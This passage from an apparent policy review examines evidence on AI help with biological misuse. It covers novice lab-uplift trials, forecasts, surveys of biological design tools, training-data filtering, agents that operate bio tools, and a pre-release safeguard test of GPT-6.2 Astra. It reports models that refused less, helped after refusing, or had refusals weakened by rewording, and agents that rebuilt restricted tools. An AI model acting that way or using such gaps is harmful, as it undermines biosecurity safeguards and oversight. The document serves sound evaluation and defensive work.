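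Each test in the study also used only some of the 57 participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without models over two months. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each. Results on six of the eight sets of tasks therefore depend on the same ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good or bad at using a chatbot.

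Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A novice would often have done better by pasting each question into a good model and copying its answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as well as they could. A risk estimate based on a model's own score can therefore overstate how much the model helps novices today, but novices could close much of the gap by learning to use models better.

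### Why the benefit shrank in the laboratory

A computer test ends with a correct answer, but in a laboratory a person has to act on the answer, often over several days, and then work out why the result looks wrong. Chan and colleagues compare the two studies in their review and suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

The participants in the computer study also had an advantage because an expert had written their questions in the right technical terms and included the relevant facts. Active Site's novices had to notice a problem, decide which details mattered and put it into words themselves. Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to ask useful follow-up questions or recognise a wrong answer. Benchmarks written by experts would not reveal this difficulty.

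The records of how people used the models fit this explanation. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone do a procedure probably teaches hand skills better than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without models came to think that models would have helped them more.

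Heavy users of the models were also not significantly more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that the models were useless, because people who are struggling may well ask more questions.

An early version of the Los Alamos study used a form of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this problem, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

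Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, measured the effect of wrong advice on one of Active Site's core tasks. Participants had to choose suitable materials and a method before doing any laboratory work, a problem that a model could solve on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, and 12 people went on to succeed. Most people therefore seemed to have the right plan but to have failed at the laboratory work.

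But many of the 56 people had asked for several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt, and found that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the physical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan were likely more careful or better informed than the rest. Still, wrong advice seems to explain a good part of the disappointing result on this task, though not all of it, because 17 people had a workable plan and failed anyway.

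This matters because models can stop giving wrong advice much faster than people can learn laboratory skills. The 2026 models give more accurate advice and cope better with badly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find greater uplift.

People who find the trial reassuring often point to novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on this barrier. The trial gives their view some support. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find growing cells difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI. The other two core tasks were harder than expected, so "laboratory skill" is too broad to treat as one barrier.

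It is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates what novices could do outside it. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only 156 hours and could not do homework or ask another person for help, limits that a determined person would not face.

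### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a success rate of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. The actual rates were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with models.

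The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, but there were only 17 of them, so their result is noisy. People who do a procedure every week may forget how hard it was to learn. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, although they still expected models to double the success rate.

These mistakes are relevant to the weakest kind of evidence in SecureBio's ranking, which includes reasoning from interviews with experts. The question was in the experts' own field and its answer was due in months, yet most of them got it wrong in the same direction.

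Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after forecasters learned the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%, roughly double the original. They evidently thought that a novice who succeeded in such a trial would still face other obstacles to causing an outbreak.

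For an actual repeat of the trial in 2026, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the model group would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models before, but these forecasts may be too low because they made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures came from mistakes that newer models avoid.

### Why trials cannot cover every release

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of concentrated work, according to a post on METR's website by a researcher who helped run it. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit the participants. During the trial, AI companies released four new frontier models. Participants got access to two of them partway through, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but Claude Opus 4.1 was added only four days before the end. The paper came out the following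 February.

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, about a third of the time Active Site's participants spent in the laboratory.

The post considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation, a bigger obstacle to trials than money. It estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a trial costs about as much as building a good benchmark. A benchmark can test many models, but that advantage shrinks if models outscore the experts within months. At Active Site's cost per participant, a trial with 320 people in each group would cost about $8 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

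Developers have fitted smaller trials into their schedules by asking people to write a plan rather than carry it out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed only Anthropic as having reported a trial. That trial, for Claude Opus 4, put 8 to 10 people in each group and gave them up to two days.

Anthropic ran a more demanding version in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology task, and graders checked each plan for 18 errors that would each make it fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors and did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan. Five plans the model wrote alone averaged 4.0 errors, so here too the people added little to the model.

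Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat an average below 1.8 errors as notable. If all 18 errors were equally likely and independent, about 15% of plans would contain no errors at an average of 1.8, compared with fewer than 1% at the observed average of 4.3. The result was therefore some way above the threshold. But the groups were too small for fine comparisons. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, worse than the 5.6 in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. The difference may be partly due to chance and partly because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours.

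A written plan also leaves out the physical work, so these trials are closer to the Scale AI study than to Active Site's. They are fast enough to inform a release decision, but they cannot show what would happen in a laboratory.

### Two trials a year

As a compromise, the post on METR's site proposes that developers keep testing every release with benchmarks while a separate team runs a full laboratory trial about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean for real users. One trial could test several models, since adding another is straightforward once the participants are there. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. If the need for evidence became more urgent, a permanent trial could keep recruiting people and give each new group the latest models.

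This seems the most practical answer to the timing problem, but a trial of the same size would still detect only large changes. By the formula above, detecting a rise of 15 percentage points from the internet group's 6.6% takes about 80 people per group. A repeat with 77 people per group would therefore have a good chance of detecting an effect if models raised the success rate to over 20%, but would probably miss a rise to 13%. Researchers could look at progress through intermediate steps, which more participants complete, though they would then have to argue that getting further means more risk.

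The proposal also assumes that developers can reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is more helpful than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards, and some months of higher risk may be tolerable. The post acknowledges that this reasoning fails for releases that nobody can withdraw, including any open-weight release, and when a few months of exposure would be too dangerous. It also says that safeguards should be ready before a trial shows they are needed.

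Each trial would still test only one threat model. Active Site tested whether AI could enable a novice to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The result is weak evidence of how much AI would help a state programme or a team of specialists trying to create something new.

### Novices or experts

Some critics of the trial think novices were the wrong people to test. Experts can use a new model better than novices can, so they should benefit from it first. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, trained people may have had useful help for a year or more. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

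The reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass harm if they could. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would then have 300 such novices and an average of 0.2 such experts. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to produce the same number of successful attacks. A ratio that large is conceivable for work that hardly any novice could finish. The calculation assumes that intent is equally common among novices and experts, and ignores organised groups, which can recruit the expertise they need.

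There is little data on whether people with more biology experience gain more from the models. Hong and colleagues looked for this difference in how well participants grew cells and found no sign of it (P = 0.27). But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so there were few experienced people to compare.

An exercise Anthropic reported in September 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closer. Two teams that included specialists in the relevant field and three that included general microbiologists each used the model on a design problem. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is their opinion and does not replace a comparison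 with a group working without the model, but it fits the idea that models help trained people work in a neighbouring field.

The same document reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Expertise may therefore matter less for getting a plan from a model than for knowing which parts of the plan to reject.

METR agrees in its post that trials with experts are needed and calls for researchers to begin piloting them now. These trials will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, work on new problems has no agreed standard of success, and the participants could do more with what they learn, so the research needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than undergraduates do, so two randomly chosen groups are hard to compare unless they are large.

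One remedy is to compare each expert with themselves, on one task with the model and a similar task without it. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, this design needs only about 15% as many people as a trial with two separate groups. Half the experts would have to start with the model and half without it, because people learn from the first task. Researchers would also need two tasks of equal difficulty, and as Active Site found, the difficulty of even one task is hard to judge in advance.

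## Biological design models and agents that use them

Most public evidence on AI and biological misuse is about general-purpose language models. Biological design models get much less testing. For *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), Epoch AI collected 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, including the leading language models and some research agents. Developers reported tests for dangerous abilities for only 2.3% of them, and 68% of that group were leading language models. That leaves about nine specialised systems with a reported test.

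### Why tests for chatbots do not transfer

A handful of companies build the leading language models, and they employ people to test for misuse. Universities build most biological design models, according to Epoch AI, although it had developer information for only about 72% of its entries. The Centre for the Governance of AI points out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these developers work in many countries, which makes self-regulation less likely to succeed. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) add in *AI and biosecurity* that academics are under pressure to publish quickly and often lack biosecurity expertise.

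The amount of computing used to train a model is also a poor guide to whether it needs attention. Where Epoch AI could find estimates, training took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or anything from about a day on one chip to a project costing millions of dollars. Even the largest of these runs used about a hundredth as much computing as the leading language models. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, needed only about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of biological data limit these models more than computing does, so a small training run is little evidence that a model is harmless.

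Testers can give the same written questions to any language model, but biological design models differ in their inputs and outputs, so each type needs its own test. A test for protein design tools would not work on software that assembles genomes, as Smith, Rose and colleagues note in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Testers also need to operate each tool well, because a low score may otherwise reflect their own lack of skill. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) gives as its example of a biosecurity test for this kind of model the one for Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA from all forms of life. That test reused ProteinGym, a benchmark that researchers had built to measure ordinary scientific performance.

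Developers share much of this work openly. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of models came with the code to run them and 46% with their training data, but only 23% with their weights. Withholding the weights gives less protection here than it does for a large language model, because anyone with the data and a description of the method can retrain a small model at modest cost.

About one in five models in the survey is a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models called ESM-2. Testing a popular base model therefore provides some information about the models built on it, but their extra training may have given them abilities the base model lacks.

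### Designs that only a laboratory could check

Testers can check a model's answer to a virology question against an answer key, but there is no key for a protein that has never existed. The usual way to find out what such a protein does is to make it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so researchers have to test many to find the good ones. This is routine in developing medicines, but when the goal is to find out whether a model can design something dangerous, making and testing its designs could cause the kind of accident that the evaluation was meant to help prevent.

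Computer programs can estimate whether a design would work, but their errors can easily obscure whether a model produces any working designs. Suppose 1 in 100 of model A's designs would work in a laboratory and none of model B's would. A computer check that approves 80% of working designs and 10% of the others would approve 10.7% of A's designs and 10% of B's. A tester could measure this gap precisely by generating tens of thousands of designs. But the same gap would appear if none of A's designs worked and the check wrongly approved 10.7% of them instead of 10%. Generating more designs would not show which explanation is right, because the uncertainty is about the check's error rate.

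Testers can instead make and measure harmless designs. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations of this sort. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing whether AI-enabled robots can carry out a harmless laboratory synthesis by themselves, and setting a warning threshold based on the percentage of steps they automate. That measure is easy to standardise, but it counts every step equally. A system that automates 19 steps out of 20 could still be useless to a novice if the remaining step needs an expert.

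A harmless proxy task is least reliable for a model whose developers removed data on dangerous organisms from its training. Such a model may do well on the proxy but badly on the real task it stands in for, so testers could overestimate the danger. If someone later restores the missing knowledge, the proxy result could become accurate.

Laboratory results so far suggest that the worst outcomes are still some way off. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in a laboratory that it worked. In the nearest result they describe, researchers used AI-generated genomes to make 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. They stress that success at one stage does not establish success at the next, from predicting what a protein does to designing a new protein, designing a whole genome and producing a harmful organism. A pass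 on an early-stage test is therefore hard to interpret, as is a language model's high quiz score.

### What the surveys counted

Bengio and colleagues report three figures about biological AI tools, drawn from two studies that used different sets of tools. Only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source.

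Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, though the most capable models tended to have more of them. Epoch AI's larger survey the following year found safeguards in 3.2% of models overall. They were present in 95% of leading language models and 1.4% of all the others, or about 17 models.

Epoch AI probably missed some safeguards. It used language models to review most of the papers, and people then checked every entry where a language model had reported a safeguard. This check removes false positives, but it does not find safeguards that the language models missed or that developers never wrote about. Still, the survey would need to have missed about 40 models with safeguards for the true share to reach 5%.

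A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how many of the unprotected models need protection. Many of them do narrow jobs, such as predicting which small molecule will bind to a drug target, and may add little to what an attacker could do. Existing safeguards may also be ineffective, and Epoch AI did not try to assess whether they work.

The other two figures come from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2025. Their researchers identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the researchers rated 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case.

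Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were rated Red, and eight of those 13 (61.5%) are open source. Reclassifying a single tool would change the open-source percentage by about eight points. The finding still matters, because one sufficiently dangerous open tool would be enough to cause concern. But the 23% cannot be applied to all 1,107 tools, which would imply about 250 Red ones. The researchers picked the 57 for being advanced, so the real number is probably much lower.

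The 61.5% is also harder to interpret because, according to Bengio and colleagues, the tools were rated high-risk for their accessibility as well as their capabilities. If so, open tools were more likely to be rated Red in the first place, which partly explains their high proportion in that group.

Comparing capability with access directly is a better test of whether developers hold back risky tools. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between the two in the Index. With only 57 tools, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 could easily go undetected, so developers may be slightly more careful with dangerous tools than the result suggests, but there is no sign that they are much more careful. The lack of correlation is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that capable models have more safeguards, because a model can be very good at biology without being especially useful for harm.

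Steph Guerra of RAND says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about what drug companies keep private. Epoch AI warns that outsiders know little about the companies' internal models, so the published surveys cannot confirm that open tools and data pose the greater risk.

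These counts go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND is now building an observatory to replace its one-off index. The observatory will use a language model to process the technical descriptions of new tools and suggest which ones experts should review first. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools, but says a good result will not certify that a tool is safe.

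### Filtering the training data

Nearly all leading language models with safeguards screen requests or answers during use, but only 6% of specialised models with safeguards do. About a third of these specialised models instead leave dangerous sequences out of their training data. This seems well suited to open models, because users can delete a filter that runs alongside a model but cannot retrieve knowledge the model never acquired.

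*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a framework to test whether filtering hazardous data out of training keeps the knowledge out of a model. It concludes that current filtering may not be particularly effective. In some cases users could quickly restore the excluded knowledge, and some of it may already have been present in the filtered model.

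The knowledge was recovered only in some cases, and recovering some knowledge about viruses is a long way from designing a dangerous one. Chan and colleagues describe a separate study that reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2, and they call the recovered ability modest. Filtering probably still makes misuse harder, but a test of the filtered model is not conclusive when anyone can download the model.

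The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution and published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had nevertheless adapted the model to viruses that infect humans. These scientists were working with a harmless family of viruses and had no bad intentions.

A realistic test would therefore cover the model after such changes, as OpenAI's worst-case study did for gpt-oss. A university group could often afford the computing, since fine-tuning a small model is cheap. But the group would then have created the more dangerous model it was worried about and would need to keep it secure.

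### Deciding what deserves a test

Nobody can design careful tests for more than a thousand tools, so several groups have proposed ways to reduce the work. The proposals differ mainly in whether they limit the dangers testers look for, the models that need testing, or the use of testing itself.

Pannu and colleagues want testers to look first for abilities that could help someone cause a pandemic in people, or comparable outbreaks in animals or plants, because these would have the gravest consequences. Toxins and diseases that do not spread between people would come later, because their harm is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues would also organise tests around abilities, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, rather than a list of named pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, but they miss new threats and can give false reassurance.

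They acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice instead gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. Which approach prevents more harm depends on probabilities that they do not estimate. An event that is 1,000 times worse than another but 10,000 times less likely has a tenth of the expected harm. The case for starting with pandemics is stronger if the gap in likelihood is smaller, or if society could not recover from the worst outcomes. Either way, an attack with something that does not spread could still kill many people, and a tool that helps with such an attack might pass every high-priority test.

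Pannu and colleagues call the categories in their proposal generic and say that someone still has to turn them into standard tests for each type of model, with thresholds set in advance. Only one of the emerging AI abilities they gave as examples had been fully achieved and confirmed in a laboratory when they wrote, so testers would have to set thresholds for the others before anyone had fully demonstrated them.

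Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a US agency test only a narrow class of biological models before release, with a presumption in favour of openness. A model would qualify for testing if its developers trained it on very large quantities of biological data with very large computing resources, such as 10²⁶ operations. It would also qualify with less computing if it learned from especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their ability to spread.

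The example computing threshold is 100 times the largest biology-specific run in Epoch AI's survey, so none of those runs would have reached it. An earlier US reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Pannu and colleagues say that some models had crossed that threshold by the time the government revoked the rule in January 2025. AlphaFold 2 would have been below both thresholds.

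In practice, then, the rule about sensitive data would account for most of the specialised models covered. It is the better of the two criteria, since data seem to limit these models more than computing does, but officials can check the size of a computing cluster more easily than the contents of a training set. Small models trained on public data would remain outside the rule, as would models that become dangerous only after someone fine-tunes them. Bloomfield and colleagues say that oversight has to allow for changes after release.

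A US rule alone would have covered most of the largest models at the time. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 58% of the publications they examined had a US author, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing.

Smith and colleagues doubt that tests should come first. They would have experts review the scientific literature and consult people who know the tools. This costs much less per tool than testing, so it can cover far more tools. If the experts found a worrying group of tools but could not settle how dangerous they were, specialists would probe those tools directly, and their findings could then become automated tests. Smith and colleagues also worry that a test can be hazardous. To check whether a tool can complete a step towards a weapon, somebody has to work out how to complete that step, and the test then contains the instructions.

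A literature review can only assess what researchers have measured and published. A team that builds a protein design tool usually reports how well it works for medicine or industry, but seldom how well it would work for anything else. Tools that companies keep private may not appear at all. Expert judgement is also fallible in this field, as the forecasts for Active Site's trial showed. A review seems a sensible way to sort a thousand tools into those that need attention and those that probably don't, but it would be weak evidence for clearing a tool that experts already suspected.

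The newest proposal, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), by Lee and five other researchers at RAND, sets out an "if-then" framework for what should happen once someone has found a dangerous ability. If a tool reaches a stated level of a hazardous ability, policymakers respond with actions chosen for that ability. Some of the actions prepare for advances that have not happened yet. The researchers argue that no existing mechanism connects safeguards to specific advances in this way, and that current governance cannot react to them in anything close to real time.

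Agreeing on responses in advance avoids arguing about them after a tool is popular, but someone still has to notice when the condition for a response has been met. Developers report tests for about nine of more than a thousand specialised systems, so the first sign of a dangerous ability may well be a published paper with its code already online, when it is too late to restrict access. For open tools, the threshold has to be low enough that the response begins while the tools are still fairly harmless, so some responses will look unnecessary at the time.

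These proposals are compatible. A government could use expert review to choose the tools, test the riskiest ones for abilities relevant to pandemics, and have responses ready for each result. But it would still assess each tool separately, while users increasingly have agents that can operate several.

### What an agent adds

To use a specialised biological tool, a person has to choose the right one, prepare the data in the right form, type commands, interpret technical output and often pass the result to another tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, explains in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that an agent could help with all of these steps. It could make existing abilities available to more people without advancing biology.

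Suppose a project has five such steps and a novice has a 30% chance of getting each one right (the numbers here are invented). The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If an agent raises the chance at each step to 80%, the novice succeeds about 33% of the time, more than 130 times as often. A test of the design tool would not detect this increase, because the tool has not changed. A written biology exam for the language model could also miss it, because the agent's help depends more on operating software and correcting its own errors than on recalling facts about viruses.

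The Forum distinguishes this lowering of barriers from what it calls raising the ceiling of harm. Skilled people can already run the tools, but an agent might let them connect more tools, try more designs and revise each one more often than they could by hand. To test for this, testers would instead have to measure whether experts with an agent achieve something that experts with the same tools but no agent cannot. The difficulties of running trials with experts would apply here too.

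The brief is a preliminary account based on conversations with experts, and the Forum reports no measurements of its own. It cites initial tests by RAND in which language-model agents could already select and operate biological tools at a basic level. SecureBio's related test, ABLE, requires an agent to use biological AI tools in a protein design task with dual-use potential. In a report on an April 2026 assessment, SecureBio called an OpenAI model's results on its agent tests, including ABLE, strong but less conclusive than those on its question sets.

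Ordinary coding products have already changed how biologists work. Researchers can now describe what they want to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and the agent writes and debugs the code that runs the biological software, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. Bengio and colleagues caution that little research exists on how much easier this makes the tools for novices to use, or how it affects overall risk.

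The agent's results still depend on its tools. NTI reports that large general models of biology do worse than purpose-built ones at some tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be. An agent connected to poor tools might produce poor designs faster. But an agent can choose a purpose-built tool for each step, so one biological model's weaknesses are less informative about the whole system than they would be if the user had only that model.

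Restricting access to a tool gives less protection if an agent can rebuild it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the ReproBAIT test. The Forum therefore wants evaluations to test whether agents can rebuild restricted tools or restore abilities that developers deliberately removed. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because agents may not comply with them.

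Monitoring has to change for similar reasons. A classifier that reads conversations may flag nothing when an agent downloads a dataset, runs a program and sends the output to another program, even if the sequence would worry an expert. The Forum says that developers should monitor for signs of misuse across all of these actions, but notes that they may struggle to find suitable data for building such classifiers. Stricter monitoring could also block more beneficial work, which people interviewed for NTI's scan suggested the safeguards on language models already do often.

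The Forum asks for tests of models and tools together but does not specify which combinations to try. The 57 tools in the Global Risk Index alone make 1,596 pairs, so there are too many combinations to test exhaustively, as there are with language models alone. A practical compromise would be to test every new language model with the same published, expert-chosen list of tools and to report the result as applying to that list. This would allow fair comparisons between models, and testers could add important new tools as they appeared. Language model developers could run such a test themselves, though the Forum says they are not in a position to monitor all the biological tools that others release.

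The list would need frequent updating. Epoch AI's database covers about 17 months, which works out at roughly 70 new models a month.

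## Independent assessment in the weeks before release

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives three reasons for developers to bring in outside testers: they can confirm a developer's safety claims, use methods the developer did not choose, and supply expertise it lacks. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good case study because the dates, the versions tested and the main finding are public.

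### Eighteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

During this time, SecureBio ran five sets of expert-level questions, two agent benchmarks and a test of refusals. Its virologists also questioned the model by hand to see what it knew and what it was willing to say. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

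The October report mattered more than the final one because it described the worst problem early enough for OpenAI to find a fix, check it and have someone outside the company check it again. If OpenAI had first heard about the problem on November 13, it would have had four days to do all this.

### What each version can show

OpenAI protects the model with trained refusals and classifiers. SecureBio received versions with both protections, with only the trained refusals, and with neither. The table includes the results on one high-hazard task, which the rest of this account describes only in general terms.

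| Version | Trained refusals | Classifiers | What a test of it can show | Requests refused on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Off | Off | What the model is able to do | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | On | Off | What the model refuses by itself | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | On | Off | Whether the fix worked | 100% |
| Production (three configurations) | On | On | What users would get | 100% |

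The version without safeguards scored about 70% on the task, so the other versions' refusals withheld help that the model could give. But that score does not measure the help available to the public. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the same warning about its results, which come from versions with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

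The classifiers in the production versions blocked every request on the task, so testers could not see how the model would have responded. If OpenAI had supplied only these versions, SecureBio would have recorded 100% in both October and November, and nobody outside the company would have known that one of the two layers had almost stopped working on this task.

Even "production" can cover several settings. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A result from an ordinary account does not show how the model treats those users.

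### The drop in refusals

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this task before release, even with their classifiers off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused about one in fifty. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that the help could still be applied to a harmful case. After the preliminary report, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

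The production versions had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would have got no help with the task even before the fix. The model's weak refusals would have mattered if someone got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. As an invented example, suppose the classifiers miss 1 dangerous request in 100 and the two layers make their mistakes independently. About 98 in 10,000 dangerous requests would then get help if the model refused 2.1% of those that reached it, compared with 1 in 10,000 if it refused 99%.

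A short test is well suited to finding a failure this large. If the model had still been refusing 99% of the time, the chance of it helping with ten independent requests in a row would have been 1 in 10²⁰. A tester can notice such a change in about an hour. The skill lies in having the right task ready, with results from earlier models to compare against. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on the task but its successor did not, so testers have to repeat the task for every model.

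The clean result after the fix is weaker evidence than the failure before it. A refusal rate of 2.1% requires at least 47 runs. If SecureBio tested the updated version only 47 times and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, and that limit would apply only to this task and the wordings tested.

OpenAI also knew which task had exposed the problem, so its fix could have been narrow. It may have made a wider change too. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety document, which says the company adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the model's resistance to jailbreaks got worse. The quoted statement does not mention SecureBio's finding, and this adjustment may be separate from the fix.

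The best check on a narrow fix is a set of similar tasks the developer has never seen. SecureBio keeps such holdout sets for its evaluations and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on the tasks it shares. It gives developers only summary figures so they cannot tune a model to particular questions, and its contracts forbid them from training on any part of the tests. These measures don't help with tasks that no tester thought to include, so a similar gap elsewhere in the model could have gone unnoticed in October and still be there.

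### The week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It received two checkpoints, both with the biological content filters off. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking with the models while the team ran its question sets and agent tasks.

The lack of certain model versions limited SecureBio's work at least as much as the lack of time. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4, but only the GPT-5.4 figure included the model's classifiers, so SecureBio could not tell from the comparison what users would get. On a set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability. SecureBio had both kinds of version it needed in November, but this time it lacked a production version, which would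 have addressed the first problem, and a version without safeguards, which would have addressed the second.

In the long conversations, the model tended to give general direction but hold back practical detail, a pattern that a refusal count would miss. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the model helped novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from a well-chosen direction. As with the protein-design software, the model sometimes kept helping after a refusal. On another agent task, it refused wholly or partly 23% of the time, yet usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

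SecureBio said it did not systematically test whether people could get round the safeguards. Even without a concerted effort, its scientists weakened some refusals by rewording requests. That is a reason for concern, but a week of testing with three experts does not measure how often a determined user would succeed.

### Testing refusals instead of ability

Safeguard tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, so testers do not have to prove that the model lacks an ability. The tests therefore remain useful after a model has outscored every expert.

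Refusal tests also take less work to grade, because a refusal is usually easier to recognise than a flaw in an experimental plan. Developers can act on the results quickly, too. OpenAI fixed the refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra within a week, but it could hardly have removed the underlying knowledge in that time.

SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 specialists with PhDs wrote them by hand and reviewed them in three rounds. The prompts fall into three groups:

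- 249 on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for everyone
- 149 on dual-use research, which it should refuse for the public but could answer for verified scientists
- 144 on harmless biology, which it should always answer

Many of the harmless prompts deliberately come close to a dangerous subject, for example by asking about a risky topic only in general or widely known terms. The prompts also vary in tone and directness, so a model cannot do well just by reacting to alarming words.

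Each model answers every prompt ten times, which makes 5,420 answers. An expert spending 15 minutes on each answer would need 1,355 hours to grade them all, so three small language models vote on whether an answer contains the substance of what the user wanted. Their votes were unanimous about 96% of the time.

### How widely models differ

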